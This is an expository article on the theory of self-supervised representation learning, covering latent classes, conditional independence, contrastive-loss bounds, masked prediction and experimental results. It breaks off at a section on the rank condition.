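# Why self-supervised pretraining makes learning from few labels easier: the latent-class explanation and its assumptions

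## What has to be explained, and the argument in brief

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using answers that come from the input itself. For example, the network fills in a missing word, restores the colours of a greyscale photograph, or recognises which two crops come from the same picture. These are called *pretext tasks* because their answers are of little interest in themselves. The useful product is the trained network, the *encoder*, which turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), the *representation* of x. A later *downstream task*, typically sorting inputs into classes that people have defined and labelled, starts from these representations instead of raw pixels or words.

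Pretrained encoders often learn a downstream task from a few labelled examples per class, which researchers call few-shot learning. The reason is not obvious, because a pretext task adds nothing to what the input already contains, and the network gets no information during pretraining about which classes will matter later. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2021) states this puzzle in its title and offers an answer. In *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, Oberman (2026) counts the curve of accuracy against number of labels among the most reported facts about representation learning, but still finds it under-explained.

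One family of explanations treats the data as a mixture over hidden classes. If two parts of an input are related only through the class, then any information in one part that helps predict the other must be information about the class. A network that does well on the pretext task has therefore already learned most of what it needs to separate the classes, and labels are needed only to name them.

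### Measurements with few labels

In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately images can be classified from a few labels using DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta that learns without labels. They froze the encoder's weights and trained only a linear classifier on its representations. They tested it on eleven datasets, including pets, car models, flowers, aircraft, textures, satellite photographs and the thousand categories of ImageNet. The table gives the mean accuracy across the datasets, next to earlier figures for a linear classifier on CLIP, an encoder of similar size that learns by matching pictures to captions.

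| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv3 | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 45.8% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 74.5% | 78.8% |

Both rows use the same kind of classifier, so most of the gap presumably comes from the representation. Bensaid and colleagues add a caveat in an appendix, however. Meta assembled DINOv3's pretraining images by retrieving web pictures similar to those in a set of seed datasets that it did not list. For the previous version, DINOv2, the seeds included the training images of nine of these eleven benchmarks. An encoder pretrained on fewer pictures of aircraft and orchids might do worse. The latent-class explanation would also predict this, because it assumes that the downstream classes already occur in the unlabelled data.

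The table does not include a network without pretraining. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) makes that comparison, but it trains the whole network on the labelled images instead of freezing the pretrained part. With 5% of the labels, from roughly 168 embryos, a network pretrained on embryo images scored 70.2% and one without pretraining scored 45.7%. The advantage shrank as the share of labels grew.

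This gain depends on how the unlabelled data are used, not only on how plentiful they are. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025), a survey of the theory, shows this with a toy problem in which two classes form intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, with 15 labelled points and up to 1,000 unlabelled ones. A standard classifier fitted to the 15 labelled points reached 70% accuracy, and retraining it on its own guessed labels for the other points did not help. Kernel principal component analysis, a classical compression method, did not improve with more unlabelled points either. Accuracy did rise with the number of unlabelled points under a self-supervised method that gives a point and a randomly altered copy of it similar representations. An explanation therefore has to identify which property of the pretext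 task reveals the class.

### Two kinds of pretext task, and the linear probe

*Masked prediction* hides part of the input, X₂, and trains a network to predict it from the visible part, X₁. Lee and colleagues study the simplest form, in which the network ψ minimises the average squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|X_2-\psi(X_1)\|^2$. Language models apply the same scheme to words, but they predict a probability for each possible word instead of minimising squared error.

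*Contrastive training* restores nothing. It compares representations of whole inputs. The procedure takes a *positive pair*, two data points x and x⁺ that ought to count as similar, and a *negative example* x⁻, a point picked at random. In practice the positive pair usually consists of two *views* of one input, that is, two randomly altered versions such as different crops of one photograph. A common loss for one such triple is

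$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})}}{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})}+e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x^{-})}}.$$

The product $f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})$ is large when the two representations point the same way, so the loss is small when x lies closer to its partner than to the random point. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the full procedure in *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey*. They ran contrastive training on 305,583 unlabelled galaxy images, froze the encoder, and fitted a classifier on four-fifths of a separate set of 5,000 images that people had sorted into five shapes. Accuracy on the remaining fifth averaged 90.5%.

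Researchers usually examine a frozen encoder with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier on top of the encoder's output f(x). The probe has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class c and picks the class with the highest score $w_c^{\top}f(x)$. It cannot build complicated features of its own, so if it succeeds with few labels, flat boundaries must already separate the classes in the encoder's output.

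### Why the size of the search matters

The number of labelled examples that a learner needs to reach a given error is its *labelled sample complexity*. It grows with the variety of functions among which the learner has to choose, and a finite list of candidates shows why. Suppose the list contains N classifiers, one of them perfect. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets m random labelled examples all right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any bad candidate on the list survives the m examples is then at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$, which drops below δ once

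$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, a list of 1,000 candidates requires about 100 labels. If specifying a candidate takes a million yes-or-no choices, the formula gives about seven million labels. For infinite function classes, such as all settings of a network's weights, theorists replace ln N with other measures of richness. A common one is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels.

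Pretraining uses unlabelled data to search through the network weights, which takes many examples, so the labels only have to choose a linear classifier. These formulas give a number of labels that is enough in the worst case, and deep networks often need far fewer, so a smaller bound doesn't show that pretraining saves labels in practice. A linear classifier can also have many weights. DINOv3's representation in the test above has 768 coordinates, so a linear probe for ImageNet's thousand classes has 768,000 weights, while sixteen labels per class give only 16,000 labelled images. The probe can still overfit unless the class information lies in a few strong directions of the representation, and a theory of few-label learning has to explain why it would lie there.

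### Latent classes and conditional independence

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, a paper that others also cite as Saunshi et al., gave the hidden classes a formal definition. There is a set of *latent classes*. Class c occurs with probability ρ(c) and has its own distribution $D_c$ over inputs, so that unlabelled data follow the *mixture*

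$$p(x)=\sum_c \rho(c)\,D_c(x).$$

The learner sees $x$ but never $c$. Classes may overlap: a photograph of a dog beside a tree has some probability under "dog" and some under "tree". The *posterior* is the probability of each class given the input, $P(c\mid x)=\rho(c)D_c(x)/p(x)$, and no classifier can do better than choosing the class with the highest posterior probability. In this framework, a downstream task consists of some of the same latent classes that generated the unlabelled data. Without that link, nothing learned from the unlabelled data would carry over to the task.

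The second ingredient is *conditional independence*, or CI. Two parts or views X₁ and X₂ of an input are conditionally independent given the class Y if

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid Y)=P(X_1\mid Y)\,P(X_2\mid Y),$$

which amounts to $P(X_2\mid X_1,Y)=P(X_2\mid Y)$. Once the class is fixed, seeing X₁ does not improve a guess about X₂. The two parts remain dependent as long as the class is unknown, and a pretext task can exploit only this dependence. Arora and colleagues build CI into their positive pairs: x and x⁺ are two independent draws from the same $D_c$.

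Lee and colleagues illustrate CI with pictures of deserts, forests and seas. The pretext task is to colour them in, so X₁ is the picture without its colours, X₂ is the background colour, and Y is the label. Someone who knows that the picture shows a forest can name the likely background colour, and the exact arrangement of the trunks adds little, so X₁ and X₂ are roughly independent given Y. In their other example, the task is to paint in the missing front of a building. The rest of the picture reveals the building's style and the position of its windows, so it helps to predict the missing part even when the label is known. CI can then hold, at least roughly, only if we treat such details as further hidden variables alongside the class. Lee and colleagues call this weakened condition approximate CI, and concede that the exact form is "rarely satisfied in practice".

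### The argument

With these definitions the explanation takes three steps.

The first applies CI to the pretext task, where it means that the target X₂ depends on the visible input X₁ only through the class.

The second concerns the best possible solution of the pretext task. Under squared error, the best prediction of X₂ is its average given X₁. The class is uncertain, so this average blends the typical targets of the classes, each weighted by its posterior probability:

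$$\psi^*(x_1)=\sum_y P(Y=y\mid X_1=x_1)\;\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid Y=y].$$

On the right-hand side, only the posterior depends on the input. A network that reaches this optimum therefore computes a function of the class probabilities, even though it was trained without class labels.

In the third step, a linear classifier recovers the class probabilities from the blended prediction. Suppose, with made-up numbers for the colouring task, that the average colour in red, green and blue is (0.8, 0.7, 0.5) for deserts, (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) for forests and (0.1, 0.3, 0.7) for seas. For a picture that is a sea with probability 0.75 and a forest with probability 0.25, the best prediction is the blend (0.1, 0.325, 0.55). Only one set of weights on the three average colours produces that blend, and the same linear map recovers the weights for every picture. The labelled examples are used to find this map. Lee and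 colleagues proved that the number of labels needed then scales with the number of classes k, rather than with the complexity of the functions that the network can express. Arora and colleagues proved a related guarantee for contrastive training, on average over tasks built from the latent classes.

The third step can fail even when CI holds exactly. If we add a class "meadow" with the same average colour as forests, a perfect colourer would give the same output for an image that is certainly a meadow as for one that is certainly a forest. No probe on that output could separate them. The step also fails if the target is only a brightness value, because a single number cannot encode the probabilities of three classes. The target has to respond differently enough to every class, which is a separate condition from CI.

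The second step describes the optimum of the pretext task, which actual training only approaches. Whether the argument applies to encoders such as DINOv3 depends on how well its conclusion holds when the pretext task is solved imperfectly or the class structure is only approximate.

### Forerunners

The idea that two views can substitute for labels if they share only the class predates deep learning. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify university web pages with few labelled examples. Each page had two views, the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. They assumed that either view would suffice given enough labels. Unlabelled pages then rule out every pair of classifiers, one per view, that disagree on some page, so labels are needed only to choose among the remaining pairs. If the two views are also conditionally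 independent given the label, unlabelled data alone can improve a classifier from slightly better than chance to high accuracy. Under conditional independence, however, only four classifications are compatible with the data: the true one, its reverse, "all positive" and "all negative". The unlabelled pages would therefore separate the two classes without identifying which is positive. In a footnote, Blum and Mitchell took this as a reason to doubt that conditional independence is plausible for real web pages. Balcan, Blum and Yang later replaced it with a weaker "expansion" condition on the data.

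Kakade and Foster (2007), in *Multi-View Regression via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, moved from classes to numerical predictions and dropped CI, which they called "overly-stringent". They assumed only that the best linear predictor from either view has an error within ε of the best predictor from both. Canonical correlation analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which two sets of measurements vary together, needs no labels. It returns a correlation $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 for each direction. With n labelled examples, the expected excess error is then at most

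$$4\varepsilon+\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{n}.$$

The sum in the numerator replaces the number of input coordinates. If a view has 10,000 coordinates but only ten directions correlate with the other view, each at 0.9, the sum is 8.1. Foster, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *Multi-View Dimensionality Reduction via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, used the two stages now familiar from pretrained encoders. They learned a projection from unlabelled data alone, then fitted least squares to the labelled data in the smaller space. Their projection was linear, and their two views came with the data. Modern pretext tasks replace the projection with a deep network and create the views by masking and cropping, so whether two views share little besides the class now depends on how the designer masks and crops the input.

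## Contrastive learning when similar pairs share a class

Foster, Kakade and Zhang learned a linear projection from unlabelled data, but Arora and colleagues proved a guarantee for any encoder, including deep networks, even if it solves the pretext task imperfectly. If the contrastive loss is low, a linear classifier on the representations has a low average loss over pairs of classes. The proof is a few lines long and uses conditional independence in only one of them.

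### How the data arise

Contrastive training with one negative example uses triples (x, x⁺, x⁻). Kontonis (2022), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, a set of lecture notes on the 2019 paper, breaks the process that generates a triple into three steps:

1. Draw two classes, c⁺ and c⁻, independently of each other according to the class probabilities ρ.
2. Draw x and x⁺ independently from the distribution of class c⁺.
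3. Draw x⁻ from the distribution of class c⁻.

Similar pairs and negatives therefore follow the distributions

$$D_{sim}(x,x^+)=\sum_c\rho(c)\,D_c(x)\,D_c(x^+),\qquad D_{neg}(x^-)=\sum_c\rho(c)\,D_c(x^-).$$

The product $D_c(x)\,D_c(x^+)$ expresses the conditional independence (CI) assumption. The negative is drawn from the whole mixture because, without labels, there is no way to ensure that it belongs to a different class. Arora and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of each $D_c$ or about ρ, since realistic generative models of images and text are hard to write down. Almost all of the restriction on the data therefore comes from the CI assumption. Kontonis finds this assumption plausible, because classes may overlap, but "still rather strong".

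Practitioners have to guess which points are similar. Quick Thoughts, Logeswaran and Lee's method for learning sentence representations, treats adjacent sentences as a similar pair and a random sentence as the negative. In an example of the result from Arora's (2019) lecture slides, *Theory for representation learning*, the representations of "The tiger rules this jungle" and "A lion hunts in a forest" have a similarity of 1.0, although the sentences share no words. A sentence about spilt milk and one about restaurants in Pittsburgh score 0.30.

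A two-way downstream task consists of two distinct latent classes drawn according to ρ, with labelled examples in equal proportion from their distributions $D_c$. In the theory, an encoder's score is its average loss over such tasks. Common classes count more in this average, and an encoder can have a low average loss and still confuse a few pairs of classes.

### The contrastive loss and the mean classifier

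Write $v=f(x)^{\top}\big(f(x^+)-f(x^-)\big)$ for the amount by which x resembles its partner more than the negative. The contrastive loss from the previous section equals $\log(1+e^{-v})$. Arora and colleagues take this logarithm to base 2, or use the hinge loss $\max(0,1-v)$ instead. Both functions, written ℓ(v) below, are convex, equal 1 at v = 0, and cost at least 1 whenever v is zero or negative. The *unsupervised loss* of an encoder is

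$$L_{un}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x)^{\top}(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big].$$

The supervised loss uses the same ℓ. A linear classifier for the classes c and c′ has weight vectors $w_c$ and $w_{c'}$, and its loss on an input x from class c is $\ell\big(f(x)^{\top}(w_c-w_{c'})\big)$. Let $L_{sup}(f)$ be the average loss over tasks with the best weights for each task. Let $L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)$ be the average loss of the *mean classifier*, whose weight vector for each class is the average representation of that class, $\mu_c=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}f(x)$. The best weights do at least as well as the means, so $L_{sup}(f)\le L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)$.

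The two losses have the same form. In the unsupervised loss, f(x⁺) replaces the weight vector for the class of x, and f(x⁻) replaces the weight vector for the other class. Contrastive training thus evaluates a classifier built from only one example of each class. The lemma below compares this classifier with one built from the class averages.

### The lemma and its proof

Let $\tau=\sum_c\rho(c)^2$ be the probability that two independently drawn classes coincide. Then every encoder f satisfies

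$$L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)\;\le\;\frac{L_{un}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The proof begins by sorting the triples by class. With c⁺, c⁻ and x fixed, the inner average runs over the partner and the negative:

$$L_{un}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c^+,c^-}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{c^+}}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{x^+\sim D_{c^+},\;x^-\sim D_{c^-}}\;\ell\big(f(x)^{\top}(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big]\qquad\textbf{(CI)}$$

This line uses conditional independence, because the partner x⁺ follows $D_{c^+}$ whatever x is. If x⁺ depended on x beyond their shared class, the inner average would be over $P(x^+\mid x,c^+)$ instead.

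The next step is Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. For example, suppose that v is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The hinge loss is then 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, while the loss at the average v = 1 is 0. Since x is fixed and v is linear in f(x⁺) and f(x⁻), averaging v replaces both random points by their class means:

$$L_{un}(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{c^+,c^-}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{c^+}}\;\ell\big(f(x)^{\top}(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big).$$

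Without CI, the average of f(x⁺) would vary with x, so it would not be a fixed weight vector and the right-hand side would not be the loss of any linear classifier. The proof needs only that the average of f(x⁺) not depend on x once the class is known, which is slightly weaker than full independence.

It remains to separate the cases. With probability τ the two classes coincide, the means cancel, and the loss is ℓ(0) = 1. With probability 1 − τ they differ, and the expression is the loss of the mean classifier on the task {c⁺, c⁻} for an input from c⁺. Either class of a task is equally likely to play the part of c⁺, so these cases average to $L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)$. Together,

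$$L_{un}(f)\;\ge\;\tau+(1-\tau)\,L^{\mu}_{sup}(f),$$

and solving for $L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)$ gives the lemma.

With ten equally likely classes, τ = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and an unsupervised loss of 0.3 gives the bound (0.3 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.22. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the mean classifier errs on at most about 22% of inputs, averaged over two-way tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the unsupervised loss reaches (1 + τ)/2, here 0.55, the bound no longer guarantees better accuracy than guessing.

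The guarantee is much weaker when a task contains many classes at once. *About contrastive unsupervised representation learning for classification and its convergence* (Merad, Yu and colleagues, 2020) extends the lemma to such tasks. With one negative and equally likely classes, its bound for tasks that compare one class with k others is k times the bound for pairs. The loss for telling all ten classes apart is then at most 9 × 0.22 = 2.0. Giving all ten classes equal probability has a loss of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3, so the bound is still informative about the loss. It no longer limits the error rate, because a mistake can have a loss as low as 1. The paper also bounds the loss over all $N_C$ latent classes when they are not equally likely, by $L_{un}(f)/\min_c\rho(c)+\log N_C$. A linear classifier with all weights at zero already achieves $\log N_C$, so this version limits only how badly the mean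 classifier can do.

### The generalisation term

The lemma concerns the expected loss, whereas training minimises an average over M triples. Let F be the set of encoders that training can choose from, such as all weight settings of one network, and let $\hat f$ be the member of F with the lowest average loss on the triples. Arora and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

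$$L^{\mu}_{sup}(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{L_{un}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}+\frac{Gen_M}{1-\tau},\qquad Gen_M=O\!\left(R\,\frac{\mathcal{R}_S(F)}{M}+R^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{M}}\right).$$

Here R is the maximum length of a representation, and $\mathcal{R}_S(F)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the encoders on the sampled triples. This term reflects the added error from searching through network weights, and it shrinks as the number of unlabelled triples grows. The complexity of F is at most d times that of the classifiers one would search through when learning a task from scratch, where d is the number of coordinates of f(x). Up to factors in d and R, unlabelled triples therefore replace the labelled examples that this search would otherwise need.

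The formula does not depend on the number of labels because the mean classifier uses the exact class means. In practice, we estimate each mean by averaging m labelled representations from the class. The expected squared distance between this estimate and the true mean is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/m$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations in that class. A few labels are enough when each class forms a tight cluster, so a theory of few-label learning has to show that the clusters are tight as well as that the loss is low.

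The theorem also assumes that training finds $\hat f$. Merad and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches a low training loss for very wide networks if the lengths of the representations stay within fixed limits. Their proof requires a fixed set of triples, so it doesn't cover the usual practice of altering the images anew at every step.

### Class collision

The unsupervised loss can never fall below τ. Sometimes the negative happens to come from the same class as the similar pair, which is a *class collision*, and then no encoder can do well. The partner and the negative are two independent draws from one distribution, and nothing distinguishes them. Splitting the triples accordingly gives

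$$L_{un}(f)=\tau\,L^{=}_{un}(f)+(1-\tau)\,L^{\neq}_{un}(f),$$

where $L^{=}_{un}$ is the average loss over collisions and $L^{\neq}_{un}$ the average over the other triples. Jensen's inequality shows that $L^{=}_{un}$ is at least 1. It equals 1 if the encoder sends a whole class to one point, and it rises as the class spreads out, because a negative from the same class then often lies closer to x than the partner does. Arora and colleagues measure the spread by

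$$s(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma(f,c)\rVert}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\lVert f(x)\rVert\Big].$$

The first factor is the standard deviation of the representations of class c in the direction where they vary most, and the second is their average length. The outer average weights each class by ρ(c)², in proportion to how often it collides with itself. The excess $L^{=}_{un}(f)-1$ is at most a constant c′ times s(f), and for the hinge loss their proof gives c′ = √2. Inserting this into the theorem yields

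$$L_{sup}(\hat f)\;\le\;L^{\neq}_{un}(f)+\beta\,s(f)+\frac{Gen_M}{1-\tau},\qquad \beta=\frac{c'\,\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

Contrastive training succeeds if F contains an encoder that separates different classes and keeps each class compact. In the example with ten classes, a loss of 0.3 could come from an average of 1.2 on collisions and 0.2 on the other triples, since 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.3. The weight β on the spread is about 0.16 in this example and drops to about 0.0014 with a thousand equal classes. Because β grows with the number of negatives per pair, Arora and colleagues argued that too many negatives can hurt. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022) examines this claim in the same framework.

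### Useful encoders that training rejects

Ideally, a stronger result would hold: the encoder $\hat f$ would do nearly as well on classification as the best encoder in F. In his lecture, Arora called this the "dream result" and pointed out that it is impossible for arbitrary encoders and tasks. Two small examples in the 2019 paper show why. Both have two equally likely classes, A and B, and a list F of only two encoders. The encoder f₀ sends every input to zero, so it is useless for classification and its hinge loss is 1 on every triple. The encoder f₁ lets a linear classifier separate the classes perfectly, yet training picks f₀. The coordinates below are illustrative.

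Suppose that each class contains a single point, and that f₁ sends A to (1, 2) and B to (−1, 4). The sign of the first coordinate separates the classes, so a linear probe has zero loss. Contrastive training, however, measures similarity by the inner product of the whole vectors. The inner product of A with itself is 5 and with B is 7, so A is scored as more similar to B than to itself. The loss is 3 when the pair comes from A and the negative from B, 0 when the roles are swapped, and 1 in a collision. Collisions make up half of the triples, so the average loss is 1.25, which is worse than the 1 that f₀ achieves. Since each class is a single point, the high loss does not come from spread within the classes. It comes from $L^{\neq}_{un}$, because the second coordinate is not needed for the classification but is large enough to dominate the inner product.

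In the other example, each class has two points, and the mean classifier also works. *Theoretical Insights into Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Khandeparkar, 2019), a student report by a co-author of the 2019 paper, places the points of each class at distances r/2 and 3r/2 along a separate axis. For r = 3, class A lies at (1.5, 0) and (4.5, 0), and class B at (0, 1.5) and (0, 4.5). Triples with different classes have zero loss. In a collision, the partner is sometimes the near point and the negative the far one, and the loss is then 5.5 or 14.5, depending on x. The average loss is 3 over collisions and 1.5 over all triples, so training again selects f₀.

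Both failures depend on F containing so few encoders. If F also contained shrunken copies of f₁, training would choose one of them over f₀. Scaling the single-point encoder by about 0.32 lowers its loss to 0.8, and scaling the two-point encoder by two-thirds lowers its loss to 0.875. The examples rule out a guarantee that holds for every F, but they don't imply that real training collapses to zero, because a neural network can usually shrink its output.

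Arora and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee under a condition that excludes both examples. Some f in F must keep each class concentrated, meaning that in every direction the deviations from the class mean have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Its mean classifier must also separate the classes by a wide margin, roughly

$$\gamma=1+c'R\sigma\sqrt{\log(R/\varepsilon)}.$$

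The margin needs to exceed the fluctuation in v caused by using a random partner instead of its class mean. The partner deviates from the mean by about σ, and f(x) has length at most R, so v fluctuates by about Rσ. If the margin is larger than this, a random point from a class does almost as well as the class mean. Up to the small error ε, the loss of $\hat f$ is then at most γ times the loss of f's mean classifier, measured with a hinge that reaches zero only at γ, plus the spread and generalisation terms. The single-point encoder fails the condition because its mean classifier puts A in the wrong class. The two-point encoder fails because R = 4.5 and σ = 1.5, so v fluctuates by about 6.75, which is more than its smallest margin of 4.5. Even with this condition, the bound compares $\hat f$ only with the mean classifiers of other encoders, so training may not select an encoder whose classes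 are linearly separable in some other way, as in the single-point example.

### Tests with pairs drawn from the true classes

Arora and colleagues needed datasets with many classes for their controlled experiments, so they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For text they built Wiki-3029, in which each of 3,029 Wikipedia articles is a class and 200 of its sentences are the examples. They trained a convolutional network on the images and a recurrent network on the sentences, each once with the contrastive loss and once with ordinary supervised learning.

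In both datasets, they drew each similar pair at random from one true class, as the data model prescribes. The test therefore satisfied the theorem's assumption by construction, and the pretraining data already contained label information, since the two images or sentences in every pair had the same label. According to the survey *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), CI holds naturally in metric learning, where labels commonly determine which points count as similar, but fails for methods that make the pair by altering one image twice.

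The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Class means" refers to the mean classifier. In its last column, the means come from only five labelled examples per class.

| Task | Supervised encoder, trained classifier | Contrastive encoder, trained classifier | Contrastive encoder, class means | Contrastive encoder, means from 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-3029, 2 articles | 97.8 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
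| Wiki-3029, 10 articles | 89.1 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 83.5 |
| Wiki-3029, all articles | 43.2 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 classes | 97.2 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 classes | 92.7 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 72.1 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 25.0 |

On two-way tasks, which the theorem covers, the mean classifier does nearly as well as a trained one, and using only five labels per class lowers its accuracy by less than two points. When the classifier must choose among all the classes in CIFAR-100, the contrastive encoder reaches about half the accuracy of the supervised one, even though its pairs satisfied the assumption exactly. This does not contradict the theorem, because a classifier with a 7% error rate against one other class can still make frequent mistakes against 99, so a good average over pairs can imply little about accuracy on the full task.

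On the images, the supervised encoder was more compact than the contrastive one. When the mean classifier used five labels per class instead of all 500, its accuracy on the 100-way task dropped from 69.9% to 67.3% with the supervised encoder and from 31.8% to 25.0% with the contrastive encoder. The supervised encoder also had a contrastive loss as low as 0.4, although it was not trained on that loss. On Wiki-3029, the supervised loss roughly followed the contrastive test loss during training, which is consistent with the lemma capturing what drives performance.

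To measure the saving in labels, Arora and colleagues trained the supervised network on only 10% of the data, 50 images per class, and compared it with a contrastive encoder whose class means came from the same number of labels. The contrastive encoder was ahead by almost 4% on the 100-way task and by 5% on the average two-way task. Its similar pairs came from the true classes, which gave it class information that the supervised network lacked. The comparison therefore shows that knowing which images belong together can substitute for knowing the names of their classes, but it does not show whether the same holds for pairs found without labels.

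### Blocks of similar points

The proof suggests an improvement to the training method. The bound is loose because Jensen's inequality compares a random point with a class mean, and an average of several points lies closer to the mean than a single point does. Suppose that the data come in *blocks* of several independent draws from one class, as the sentences of a paragraph might. Arora and colleagues take b partners from the block of x and b negatives from another block, and minimise

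$$L^{block}_{un}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(x)^{\top}\Big(\tfrac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}f(x_i^+)-\tfrac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}f(x_i^-)\Big)\right)\right].$$

Applying Jensen's inequality twice places the new loss between the two old ones:

$$L_{sup}(f)\;\le\;\frac{L^{block}_{un}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}\;\le\;\frac{L_{un}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

They tested their method, CURL, on the two controlled datasets and on IMDb film reviews. For IMDb, they trained on 560,000 unlabelled sentences from 50,000 reviews, treating each review as a block. They then fitted a sentiment classifier on 25,000 labelled reviews and tested it on another 25,000. They compared CURL with Quick Thoughts, which treats all pairs within a block as similar, using the same recurrent architecture for both. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over two-way tasks for the first two datasets.

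| Block size | CURL on CIFAR-100 | CURL on Wiki-3029 | CURL on IMDb | Quick Thoughts on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88.1 | 96.6 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| 5 points | 89.6 | 97.5 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| 10 points | 89.7 | 97.7 | 89.7 | 86.7 |

Khandeparkar held the total number of images constant in the CIFAR-100 test, so the gain from larger blocks there comes from the averaging, not from extra data. Blocks of five achieve most of that gain. This fits the theory, since each additional point moves the average closer to the class mean by a smaller amount.

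IMDb is the only one of the three tests in which no labels were used to choose the similar points. It is also the furthest from few-shot learning, because the final classifier was trained on thousands of labelled reviews. CURL beat Quick Thoughts by two to three points, which shows that the averaged loss is useful on real text, but whether the theorem explains this success depends on what the latent classes are. If they are "positive" and "negative", CI clearly fails, because two sentences from one review tend to mention the same film and actors, and so remain strongly related even once the reviewer's verdict is known.

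### Finer classes

A natural fix is to let the latent classes be finer than the labels. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) points out that the 2019 paper considers only the extreme case in which latent classes and labels coincide. It argues that CI becomes plausible again for finer categories, such as a specific type of car. For the reviews, the class could be the film, or even the individual review. Arora and colleagues had already used fine-grained classes to defend their model of similarity.

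Finer classes make CI easier to satisfy, but they also change which tasks the theorem covers. It now bounds the error in telling one film's reviews from another's, while the task of interest is to sort thousands of films into two groups. Suppose that CI holds exactly and the encoder maps each of four fine classes to a single point, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mean classifier separates every pair of classes with zero hinge loss, and the contrastive loss equals τ = 0.25, the lowest possible value. But if the downstream label groups (1, 1) with (−1, −1), and (1, −1) with (−1, 1), no linear classifier can separate the two groups, however many labels it is trained on.

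## Predicting one part of the input from another

Contrastive training can reach its lowest possible loss and still arrange four classes so that a linear classifier fails on some groupings of them. For tasks that predict a hidden part of the input, Lee and colleagues proved a theorem that rules out such arrangements by placing an explicit condition on the hidden part. It also covers all k classes at once, whereas the contrastive lemma bounds an average over pairs. But the theorem applies only to squared error and requires a network whose predictions are close to the best possible.

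### Why the label is linear in the prediction

As before, X₁ is the visible part of the input, X₂ the hidden part, here with d₂ coordinates, and Y a label with k possible values. The best prediction under squared error, the average of X₂ given x₁, can be computed class by class:

$$\psi^*(x_1)=\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]=\sum_y P(Y=y\mid X_1=x_1)\;\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x_1,\,Y=y].$$

Conditional independence (CI) removes x₁ from the inner average, which leaves the familiar blend of class averages. Write p(x₁) for the column of k posterior probabilities, and A for the k × d₂ matrix whose row for class y is the class average $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid Y=y]$. Then

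$$\psi^*(x_1)=A^{\top}p(x_1)\qquad\textbf{(CI)}$$

As in the contrastive proof, this step needs only the average of X₂ to be free of x₁ within each class.

Suppose that A has rank k, which means that no class average is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix $AA^{\top}$ then has an inverse, and

$$p(x_1)=(AA^{\top})^{-1}A\,\psi^*(x_1).$$

The posterior is a linear function of the prediction, even though it may be an extremely complicated function of the visible pixels. For any numerical coding of the label, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]$ is also linear in the prediction, because it is a weighted sum of posterior probabilities. A linear model on ψ* can therefore predict either a category or a number such as a year.

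### The rank condition

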